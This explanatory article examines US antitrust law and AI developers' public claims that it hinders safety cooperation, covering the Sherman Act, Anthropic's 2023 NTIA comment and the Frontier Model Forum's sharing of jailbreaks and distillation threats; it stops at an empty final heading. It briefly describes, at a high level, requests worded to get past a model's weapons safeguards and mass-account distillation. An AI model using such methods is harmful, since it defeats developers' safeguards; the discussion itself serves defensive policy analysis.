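# AI developers' public statements that antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety

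## What US antitrust law says about agreements between rivals

Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, forbids businesses from restricting competition, including through agreements with rivals. Since 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have said that antitrust law makes it risky for them to cooperate on safety or slow development together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for government action for this reason, according to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), a Just Security article by people who helped develop a bill on the subject. The companies made their statements in regulatory filings, essays, interviews and posts, and in September 2026 chatbot subscribers used some of them as evidence in a lawsuit. Most of the argument concerns US law, although European law also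 restricts agreements between rivals.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The central provision is section 1 of the federal Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that separate businesses made an agreement and that it restrains competition in a way the courts consider unreasonable.

Section 1 requires an agreement, though it can be informal and unwritten. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper from the Center for Law & AI Risk, explained that a developer that independently decides to pause work on a model runs little risk under section 1 because it has made no agreement with anyone. Courts have also declined to find a violation where rivals merely watch and react to one another.

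The statute's wording on restraint is too broad to apply literally, because every contract limits what the parties may do. The U.S. Supreme Court has remarked that section 1 "cannot mean what it says". Courts therefore use two tests.

Under the per se rule, some agreements between rivals are illegal whatever their purpose or effect, so a good motive is no defense. Price fixing is the standard example. The rule usually also covers agreements to divide up customers or territories and agreements to limit output.

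Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits to competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, says the test considers the nature of the agreement, the harm it could do, and whether the companies reasonably need it to achieve "procompetitive benefits". Such benefits include a cheaper product, a better one, or one that no company could have made alone.

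The boundary between the tests is somewhat flexible. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a limit on televised college football, because teams cannot play one another unless they agree on some rules. It then struck down the limit under the rule of reason. Judges are also reluctant to apply the per se rule to a kind of arrangement they have rarely seen.

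When rivals exchange information, a court may treat the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement, and sometimes the exchange is itself the violation. The U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of *United States v. Container Corp. of America*, where the Supreme Court ruled against competitors that had exchanged price information without agreeing to keep to a price schedule. FTC guidance lists price, cost, output, customers, strategic planning, and current and future business plans as the riskier subjects. That list covers the release date of an AI developer's next model, but normally not a description of a safety flaw.

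### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department and the FTC share federal enforcement, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. A violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act is a felony. *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* (U.S. Code, 2011) sets the maximum fine at $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, who can also go to prison for up to ten years. Criminal cases involve agreements to fix prices, rig bids or allocate markets, so a prosecution over a safety project seems unlikely.

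Civil suits are the more likely risk. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law, according to an FTC fact sheet. According to the FTC's *The Antitrust Laws*, any private party harmed by a violation can also seek a court order against the conduct and treble damages, which are three times the proven loss. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that they filed 844 in federal district courts in 2014, and that the yearly number ranged from under 500 to over 1,300 in the decade before.

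Many of these are class actions, which combine claims too small to be worth bringing individually. One AI subscriber loses very little when a new model comes late, but millions of subscribers claiming triple their losses can together seek a large sum. The September 2026 lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI is a proposed class action of this sort. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that its plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but not to each company slowing down by itself.

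These plaintiffs all act independently, so a state attorney general or a subscriber can still sue over a project even if the Justice Department has promised not to.

### Safety as a defence: the *Professional Engineers* case

The main obstacle for a company that wants to justify a restraint on safety grounds is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee, and the engineer had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices.

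The government sued in 1972. The society replied that price competition would push engineers into cheap, inferior work and so endanger the public. The trial court ruled against the society without deciding whether that danger was real. The U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the trial court should have examined the evidence of that danger before ruling.

The Court held that it did not need to decide whether price competition among engineers endangered the public. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect on competition, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The society's defence assumed that competition itself was harmful, which Stevens called a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, and an exception for hazardous goods would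 be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believes it is a special case should ask Congress for an antitrust exemption, a statute that places specified conduct outside antitrust law. Congress had granted such exemptions to farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

The Court also upheld an order barring the society from issuing any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical, and rejected the argument that the order violated freedom of speech.

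The decision leaves some room for safety measures. An engineer may decide alone not to quote a price, and a client may put quality ahead of cost. In a footnote, the Court noted with apparent approval that other courts had upheld safety-related limits on how a product is marketed if the limits did not harm competition and were secondary to a real aim of protecting the public. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, would have left open whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a profession's rules. Blackmun still voted against the society because its rule went much further than its stated purpose required.

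### Four forms of cooperation

Two frontier developers that want to work together on safety might share a vulnerability report, test each other's models, adopt a common safety standard, or agree to delay a more capable model. The legal risk rises in that order, because each kind of cooperation takes away more of the companies' freedom to decide separately what to sell and when.

Sharing a vulnerability report carries the least risk. A's researchers find a way of wording requests that gets past their model's safeguards against questions about weapons, suspect that B's model has the same weakness, and send B the method. B has promised nothing, and both companies can now sell a safer product. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would have trouble finding any harm to weigh. The federal agencies took a similar view of cybersecurity in 2014, when they said antitrust law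 should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of threat information. The legal risk could increase if A's report mentioned its release schedule, or if the two companies then agreed to refuse the same customer. That agreement would be a boycott, and the security motive would not settle whether it was lawful.

Testing each other's models requires closer cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead (2025) judged this kind of testing unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns and thought a court would probably uphold it. Testing unreleased models is riskier, because each company's testers would learn what the other is about to sell and how good it is. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested that fear of scrutiny might explain why the 2025 tests covered only public models.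 Companies can reduce the risk of sharing sensitive information by keeping the results away from staff who set prices and plan products, or by giving the work to an outside tester.

Companies that adopt a common safety standard start to commit themselves, and the effect on competition depends largely on what the standard requires. If A and B agree only on how to measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, customers can compare products more easily, which is good for competition. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies in 2026 that coordination on standards and safety testing is often procompetitive. If the standard also forbids the sale of any model that scores badly, it keeps products off the market, and a costly test could shut out smaller developers. The engineers' code of ethics was an anticompetitive standard set in the name of safety,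 and one contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI safety agreements, warned that industries have a long history of setting such standards.

An agreement to delay a more capable model is the hardest to defend. Suppose A and B each promise to release nothing stronger than their current models for six months while they improve their safeguards. They are rivals who have agreed to withhold a product that their customers want. A limit on output normally falls under the per se rule, so a court would not consider their reasons. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists.

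The companies might still lose even if the per se rule didn't apply. Under *Professional Engineers*, a court applying the rule of reason looks for benefits to competition, but the delay is meant to relieve the companies of competitive pressure for a while. One of the Chamber's contributors argued that the decision may bar agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm.

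The companies' best argument is that frontier AI differs from engineering in a way the law should recognise. The Court reasoned in 1978 that customers who are free to choose between sellers will consider safety as well as price. That reasoning works badly when the victims are not customers, such as people who die in an epidemic started with a model's help. Felstead thought a court might be more lenient for this reason if an independent monitor triggered the pause. The companies would add that judges have no experience of such pauses and should not condemn one without a hearing. They could present a short delay, triggered by a failed test and lifted once the fault is fixed, as a necessary part of a joint testing programme.

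A weak point in this argument is that the Court in *Professional Engineers* knew a collapsing bridge can kill people who never hired the engineer, and it referred expressly to harm to "the public at large". The companies would have to persuade a court that the scale of the danger changes the legal analysis, and the opinion offers little support for that. They have a better chance of avoiding the per se rule than of winning the case. Felstead concluded that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause under present law.

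The antitrust risk also depends on how a delay is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. They described four versions, which Felstead assessed in 2025. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and considerable if the developers sign a contract with each other to pause together. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails. This is easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failure still reduces another's output. If a law requires the pause, there is no antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

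### Routes to protection

Companies that want more legal certainty have several ways to get it, which differ in whom they bind and whether they could cover a delay. Miller, a practising lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

- A statute gives the strongest protection, because it binds every court and every plaintiff. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Congress provided that companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats for security purposes. Senator Schiff's office maintains that no equivalent protection exists for AI threats. Felstead saw some merit in the view that the 2015 act already covers some exchanges of AI research, but advised an express provision. A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration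 on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect exchanges of information about listed AI risks and, separately, agreements to delay or limit AI. Companies planning a delay would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing. Companies relying on either protection would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk.

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for joint research ventures and standards bodies, in state as well as federal cases. A venture that also notifies the agencies can limit its exposure to actual damages instead of treble damages, and may recover its legal fees if it wins. Testing and systematic study qualify, and Felstead thought that joint work on safety tests would probably fall within the act. Agreements that restrict the supply of a product do not qualify,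 which appears to rule out an agreed delay. The protection for a standards body also stops at the body itself: the act does not extend it to the companies taking part. *Just Security*'s authors doubted that the act helps much with urgent work, since it applies to formal contracts and researchers often need to talk before anyone has drafted one.

- A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act of 1950 requires the government's participation. Section 708 of the act lets the President, or an official to whom the President delegates the power, bring companies together to meet a national defence need. The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. The companies then have a defence in federal and state antitrust cases for what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical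 goods during the pandemic. It could in principle cover a delay, if the government wanted one.

- A business review letter is the Justice Department's answer to a company that describes a proposed project and asks whether the department would challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter makes a federal suit very unlikely, but it does not bind states or private plaintiffs. The company also needs a definite plan to describe. The procedure often takes months, which *Just Security*'s authors considered too slow for urgent cooperation.

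- Agency guidance covers a whole class of conduct at once. It may include a safe harbour, a published description of conduct that the enforcers say they will not challenge. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and a new administration can drop guidance just as easily as it can issue it. Like a business review letter, guidance does not bind states or private plaintiffs. The cybersecurity statement of 2014 was guidance of this kind, and enough uncertainty remained that Congress legislated the following year.

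The experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce mostly opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance. Several favoured business review letters or advisory opinions, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Guidance makes sense for vulnerability reports and joint testing, where the law is already fairly favourable and companies mainly need reassurance. It helps less when companies want to agree on a delay, because a subscriber could sue over the delay even if the companies had a letter from the Justice Department.

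### Five questions about each statement

A company that says antitrust law hinders cooperation could mean anything from a minor doubt about a phone call to a serious risk of treble damages. These questions help tell the cases apart.

1. What conduct did the company say was blocked? A complaint about sharing vulnerability reports needs much more explanation than one about an agreed delay.
2. By which rule? Some statements identify section 1, the per se rule or the law on information exchange, and others refer only to antitrust in general.
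3. Who would sue? If the company fears the Justice Department, a letter from the department could answer the fear. If it fears its own customers, only a statute or a government-sponsored agreement would give it a defence against them.
4. Had the company tested the risk, for example by seeking a business review letter? A company that never asked may still be right about the law, but its claim then rests on its own lawyers' advice, which outsiders cannot check.
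5. What relief did it ask for? Requests have ranged from clearer guidance to a "waiver", the executives' word for government permission to hold certain talks or make certain agreements, and that word does not by itself identify any of the legal routes above.

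## Anthropic's 2023 request for guidance and other early statements

### The 2020 report on trustworthy AI

Staff at AI companies were writing about antitrust law and safety cooperation by April 2020, three years before Anthropic asked the government for guidance. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed ways for developers to make claims about their systems that outsiders could check, and included a short appendix on cooperation and antitrust law. Ten of the 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, including two of the five lead authors, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger. A third lead author, Jasmine Wang, did part of the work while at OpenAI. Five authors worked at Google and one at Intel, and most of the others came from universities and research institutes. According to a note on the first page, most of the people listed did not necessarily endorse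 every part. So the appendix shows what people inside the companies knew about the law, but it doesn't commit OpenAI or Google to a position.

Brundage and colleagues worried about a race in which developers cut corners. Amanda Askell, one of the OpenAI authors, had described the same problem in a 2019 paper that Felstead quotes, writing that every developer would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each thinks it will gain by defecting. The 2020 report proposed letting developers check on one another. Several of its ten recommendations would bring competitors together, including a coalition to work out how to run and pay for outside audits, shared tools for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and exchanges of information about AI incidents. None of the ten called for rivals to hold back a model.

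In the appendix, Brundage and colleagues wrote that joint work of this kind can raise antitrust issues even when its purpose is good. They explained the per se rule and the rule of reason, and cited *Professional Engineers* to show that courts had consistently rejected safety as a defence of anticompetitive conduct. They noted that the federal agencies accept that collaboration between rivals can help competition, for example by spreading know-how or making a new product possible. They also listed three possible harms: weaker competition on price or output, more uniform products, and a slower pace of progress, which frontier developers would present as a safety measure in 2026.

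The appendix concludes that joint activities could benefit consumers and build trust between companies if "the right antitrust governance procedures are in place", but it does not describe any procedures. Brundage and colleagues warned against letting the goal of checkable claims become a cover for practices that harm consumers. They treated antitrust law as something that a carefully designed project could comply with, and didn't ask the agencies for guidance or Congress for an exemption.

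### Anthropic's comment to the NTIA

Jack Clark, another of the OpenAI authors, went on to co-found Anthropic, which raised the subject with the US government in June 2023. Anthropic was responding to the *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In April, NTIA had asked the public which voluntary or legal measures would hold AI developers to account.

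Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* opened with seven main recommendations. The last was that regulators should explain which kinds of "AI industry safety coordination" current antitrust law permits. Anthropic added that explaining how companies could work together in the public interest would reduce legal uncertainty and "advance shared goals". That week Anthropic also published a summary on its website, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, which again put the antitrust request last.

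Apart from an entry in the opening summary, Anthropic's request took up two sentences on page 19 of the comment and a short recommendation on page 20. These were part of its reply to a question about intellectual property, confidentiality agreements and trade secrets, which didn't mention antitrust. Anthropic suggested three legal changes that might help: clearer antitrust rules, confidentiality agreements for auditors, and protection for whistleblowers. It wrote that clarity on antitrust would help determine "whether and how AI labs can coordinate on safety standards". It added, "Sensible coordination around consumer-friendly standards seems possible", but said it would welcome the regulators' guidance.

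Anthropic's complaint was mild. It seems to have thought that some coordination on standards was lawful and to have wanted confirmation. It gave no example of a project that the law had stopped, didn't mention section 1, the per se rule or any likely plaintiff, and didn't report having asked the Justice Department for a business review letter. It also didn't define "consumer-friendly", which presumably meant standards that improve a product without raising its price or restricting its supply.

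Other parts of the comment suggest that antitrust was a minor concern. When NTIA asked for the most significant barriers to AI accountability in the private sector, Anthropic named three, none of which was antitrust: AI systems are very hard to evaluate, nobody had standardised red teaming, and external audits use up a lot of a developer's resources. When NTIA asked what stops information from reaching outside examiners, Anthropic pointed to the sensitivity of the data and models. In the paragraph after its antitrust request, it added that developers might worry more about an audit if competitors would see the results. That worry gives companies a reason not to cooperate, and antitrust guidance would not remove it. However, NTIA's questions were about accountability to outsiders, and Anthropic might have given antitrust more weight if asked about cooperation between rivals.

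Anthropic did not ask for permission to agree on a delay with its competitors. Its plan for dangerous models relied on the government:

- Developers would confidentially register large training runs with their home government. Anthropic suggested a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used.
- Once research had established a risk threshold, the government would require developers to evaluate every model against it.
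- If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, deployment would stop while regulators reviewed it.

Because the law would require any halt, this plan avoids the antitrust problem. The request for guidance concerned a smaller matter, common safety standards.

Another of Anthropic's recommendations carried more antitrust risk. It proposed best practices for industry groups to prohibit harmful uses such as disinformation and terrorism, along with joint work on monitoring violations. If this led companies to refuse the same customers, it could amount to a boycott. Anthropic did not connect this proposal with its request for guidance.

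NTIA could not grant the request, because the Justice Department and the FTC issue antitrust guidance. It could only pass the idea on. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations, and responded in March 2024 with the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). The report made eight recommendations to the federal government on subjects such as audits, disclosure, liability and government contracts, but none concerned antitrust. Goodman expected that better information would let companies "compete on measures of safety and trustworthiness", the same kind of competition the Supreme Court had relied on in *Professional Engineers*.

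In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines of 2000 on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them. The guidelines had been in force when Anthropic wrote its comment. They contained a safe harbour for projects whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market, as the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) explained in comments to the agencies in 2026. The safe harbour never covered agreements that are illegal per se, and a group of the largest AI developers might well have exceeded the 20% limit, but the guidelines did set out how the agencies would analyse a project.

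Anthropic still cooperated with other AI companies in some ways. In July 2023 it joined other companies in making voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and it founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

### The 2023 sentence in later writing

More than two years later, Felstead presented Anthropic's sentence about safety standards as newer than it was. His 2025 paper said there were "real concerns within frontier AI labs" about antitrust scrutiny, and cited as evidence Anthropic's request for guidance, which he said the company had made "recently". Later in the paper, he quoted the sentence on standards and dated the 2023 submission to 2024. In March 2026, he used the sentence again in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, as something Anthropic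 had "noted recently", although it was almost three years old.

ICLE quoted the same sentence to the antitrust agencies in 2026, in a passage on recent developments in AI. A footnote correctly cites Anthropic's comment letter of 6 June 2023 as the source.

The two passages that Felstead quotes therefore come from a single document. Anthropic wrote the sentence while the agencies' guidelines were in force, before the Frontier Model Forum existed and before Anthropic had tested a competitor's models. A reader of *Lawfare* could also mistake it for a comment on the law after the agencies withdrew those guidelines. The sentence is good evidence of what Anthropic thought in June 2023, but the company's 2026 statements are much better evidence of its view that year.

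A copy of the comment on Anthropic's website has "coordinate" where Felstead and ICLE both have "collaborate". ICLE cites a file labelled as a second version, so Anthropic may have revised the text. ICLE may also have taken the quotation from Felstead's article, which it cites in the same paragraph. "Collaborate" sounds slightly safer, since antitrust lawyers tend to use "coordinate" for rivals who stop making decisions separately.

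More importantly, neither Felstead nor ICLE quotes the next sentence, in which Anthropic said that sensible coordination on consumer-friendly standards seemed possible. Without it, "whether and how" could suggest that Anthropic doubted whether developers could work together on standards at all.

### Other proposals for cooperation, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI had already proposed a much more drastic form of cooperation in its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle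 the details in "case-by-case agreements", and a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This passage, known as the Assist Clause, makes no exception for antitrust law.

Felstead analysed the clause under section 1 of the Sherman Act. OpenAI could promise to stop competing without any agreement, but the other company would presumably have to accept its assistance, and the two would negotiate terms. The result could be an agreement between rivals that takes one of them out of the market. Felstead concluded only that the clause could raise antitrust issues, depending on the terms, and he thought OpenAI might never use it. The Charter does not explain what makes a project safety-conscious or how close to AGI it must be.

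In its charter, OpenAI had promised something legally riskier than the common standards Anthropic asked about in 2023. This does not show that OpenAI had considered the antitrust risk and dismissed it, because a charter is a statement of intentions and the company's lawyers could still add conditions when negotiating an agreement.

In *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues compared the public proposals of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. They judged that all three supported coordination on safety between AI companies, or between companies and governments. They noted that OpenAI had mentioned coordinating on the use of computing power and that Google's comment to NTIA might refer to coordination between companies. Only their entry for Anthropic mentioned antitrust.

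Wei and colleagues took the boldest ideas in this comparison from two OpenAI posts. *Planning for AGI and beyond* supplied the idea of limiting the computing power used for new models. *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, supplied the ideas of an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and of tracking inputs such as computing power and energy. If competitors agreed to limit computing power, a court could treat that as a limit on output, because developers need computing power to make better models. A regulator's limit would not carry that risk. OpenAI's support for a strong regulator is consistent with a regulator's limit, but the comparison's entries are too brief to show which kind of limit it meant.

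The other companies' comments to NTIA seem to have focused on regulation and on what each company was doing on its own. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* began with the safety practices the company applied to its own services. According to Search Engine Journal's summary of all four submissions, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*, OpenAI suggested that future high-risk models might need registration and licensing, and Microsoft also favoured licensing. Google wanted existing regulators to oversee AI with guidance from a central agency, and supported clarifying how existing laws apply to AI. The summary reports an antitrust request only from Anthropic.

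These summaries are fairly weak evidence that the other companies did not mention antitrust. Wei and colleagues spent nine working hours on their search, and the news article covers each company in a few paragraphs. Both include Anthropic's request, but it was easy to find as one of seven main recommendations. They could have missed a passing remark in a longer document.

Seven companies made the White House commitments of July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments included testing models before release, improving cybersecurity, paying outsiders who find security flaws, and marking AI-generated audio and images. A company can do most of this without a rival's help, so the antitrust risk is low. The Frontier Model Forum was more ambitious because it set up continuing cooperation between competitors. Its founders launched it within two months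 of Anthropic's request, without the guidance Anthropic had wanted. Antitrust doubts came up again when members later began sharing information about attempts to copy their models.

### Testimony to Congress

No AI executive is known to have told a congressional hearing that antitrust law was a barrier to safety work. Those who have testified to the Senate include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023 and May 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in July 2023.

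The evidence for this is indirect. Wei and colleagues listed Altman's 2023 testimony among the OpenAI statements they consulted, and they noted no antitrust concern for the company under safety coordination. They did not list Amodei's testimony, and their comparison predates the 2025 hearing. Felstead in *Lawfare* and ICLE both argue that antitrust uncertainty discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. A statement to senators would have supported that argument better than a line in a regulatory filing, but neither quotes one, and both rely on Anthropic's 2023 comment for a developer's own words on the subject. Both could still have missed an executive's brief mention of antitrust in a long hearing or in written answers afterwards.

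## Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, and the 2026 filings to the antitrust agencies

### Bloomberg's report on distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. According to the article, the project was held back because the companies were unsure how much antitrust guidance let them share.

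The copying works by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the Forum's members object when outsiders distil the members' models in breach of their terms of service. An outsider sends a model a very large number of questions, perhaps through many accounts so that none stands out, and trains its own model on the answers. The outsider does not need the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

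Each developer sees only the questions that reach its own service. If Anthropic detects a group of suspicious accounts and tells OpenAI how it identified them, OpenAI can look for the same signs before the copier has collected much data.

Bloomberg attributed its account to people familiar with the matter. No company is known to have expressed the antitrust doubt on the record, and it is unclear which information the companies held back. Their lawyers may have blocked only the names of suspected customers, or they may also have been wary of sharing technical details. Caution about technical details would be much more surprising, because sharing them carries little legal risk.

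This was still the most concrete claim of its kind before September 2026. It concerned a particular kind of information that particular companies were already exchanging through an existing body for a stated purpose, rather than what companies might do if the law were clearer. Anthropic's 2023 comment had asked about safety standards in general terms, without naming a project.

It was less specific about the law. "Antitrust guidance" could mean the guidelines the agencies withdrew in 2024, their statement on cybersecurity, or the advice of the companies' lawyers. The companies did not publicly identify a likely plaintiff, and neither they nor the Forum is known to have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter.

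### What the Forum has published about its agreement

The Forum is a non-profit business association. According to its *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies sit on the board that oversees it, and it does not lobby. Its members in 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out its scope with the companies' technical experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had also tried simpler exchanges. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

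The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data.
- Threats of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, including likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement also restricts what a company may do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, safety research, model evaluations and fixing a company's own security gaps. Most of the descriptions limit the use to safety or security. Under these terms, a company that learns of a weakness in a rival's model may check its own model for the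 same weakness, but may not use the information to plan a product.

The exchange was running by early 2026. The Forum reported in its February *Progress Update* that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop resources against biological and cyber misuse. It credited its legal and technical arrangements with "ensuring antitrust compliance", a phrase it used again in May. It did not explain how they do this, and none of its announcements reproduces the agreement or the antitrust rules that participants follow.

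The restrictions on scope and use probably provide much of the protection against antitrust liability. They exclude information about prices, customers and release dates, and they give a court evidence that the companies were exchanging information to make their products safer.

Distillation fits this scheme less well than a jailbreak does, and the Forum's announcements do not mention it. The nearest category is threats. Someone who opens accounts under false names to get round a ban is arguably gaining unauthorised access, and the permitted uses include systems that detect such access. Developers can also argue that a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. However, a company that stops a competitor from copying its model also protects its own sales, while fixing a jailbreak has no comparable effect on rivals.

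This may be why the Forum was confident about antitrust compliance in February while its members had doubts in April. Its lawyers had designed the agreement mainly around risks to national security and public safety. If the companies then wanted to use it against commercial copying, they would have needed to reconsider whether this complied with antitrust law.

The Forum came closer to complaining about the law in its May brief, five weeks after Bloomberg's report. It wrote that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It added that "legal ambiguity around what can and cannot be shared" can undermine such work, and called for clearer frameworks and protections. But it did not attribute the ambiguity to antitrust law. The only legal risk the brief describes in any detail is that sharing information about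 an incident might trigger a duty to report it to a regulator.

Antitrust does not seem to have been a priority for the Forum a year earlier. Its *FMF Response* (2025), sent to the White House two weeks before the Forum announced the agreement, asked the government to fund the science of testing, support international standards, expand national security testing and help with information sharing about national security risks. It did not ask for antitrust guidance or protection.

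### Whether existing law covers the exchange

The antitrust risk depends on what one company tells another and what the companies do next. Suppose one company finds that someone is distilling its model.

A might first send B a technical description of the copying, covering the kinds of question asked, their timing, and the method used to hide the link between the accounts. This should be safe. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity dealt with technical information of this general type, and it remained in force in 2026. When the agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines in December 2024, they reaffirmed in a footnote to *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns", because the sharing is valuable and the information is very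 technical.

A might also send the names, payment details and internet addresses behind the accounts. B could find the copier much faster with these, but B would also learn who A's customers are. The risk is manageable if A sends only the details of accounts it has good reason to suspect and B's sales staff never see them.

A and B might then agree that neither will serve the suspected company. This is the most legally risky step because the agreement would be a boycott. Each could instead reach the same decision alone after reading the evidence. A company that broke its contracts to copy a product would not be a sympathetic plaintiff, but a legitimate customer that both companies cut off by mistake might be.

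The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some of this conduct, even from suits by private plaintiffs. It covers exchanges of "cyber threat indicators" and help against a cybersecurity threat. An indicator can be a method of defeating a security control, and using false identities to escape a ban might qualify as one.

It is uncertain whether the act covers sharing information about distillation. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the information in it. A copier receives answers that the developer's system is built to give, and the weights stay secret. The developers would have to argue that reconstructing a model's abilities from its answers breaches the model's confidentiality, or rely only on the copier's use of false accounts.

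Congress also excluded conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Bloomberg described the distillation attempts as violations of the companies' terms of service. The exclusion might not reach business customers, whose contracts may not count as consumer terms, and it would not apply if the copier had also bypassed a technical barrier. It could apply to someone who paid for an ordinary subscription and trained a model on the answers.

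The act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, prices or plans for future competition. So even if distillation counts as a cybersecurity threat, the act would not protect an agreement among developers to refuse to serve the same customer.

On 5 December 2026 the act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress had let it lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it temporarily. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted it extended to 2035. They wanted the extension included in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, as Starks (2026) also reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. A long-term renewal was held up in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chaired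 the committee responsible, insisted that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

If the act expired, it would still protect companies for information they had already exchanged. For new exchanges, they would again have to rely on the 2014 statement, which does not bind private plaintiffs.

The companies could also have asked the Justice Department whether it would challenge their agreement. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. In 2014 it gave a similar answer to CyberPoint, a company planning a platform on which businesses could share reports of cyberattacks. The Forum's agreement is specific enough for the department to answer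 such a request, because it covers a defined project and sets written limits on scope and use.

The companies' doubt was therefore reasonable about customer names, joint refusals, and whether the 2015 act covers distillation at all, but weak about technical descriptions of an attack. Outsiders cannot judge how much the law hindered the companies without knowing which of these they held back.

### Project Glasswing

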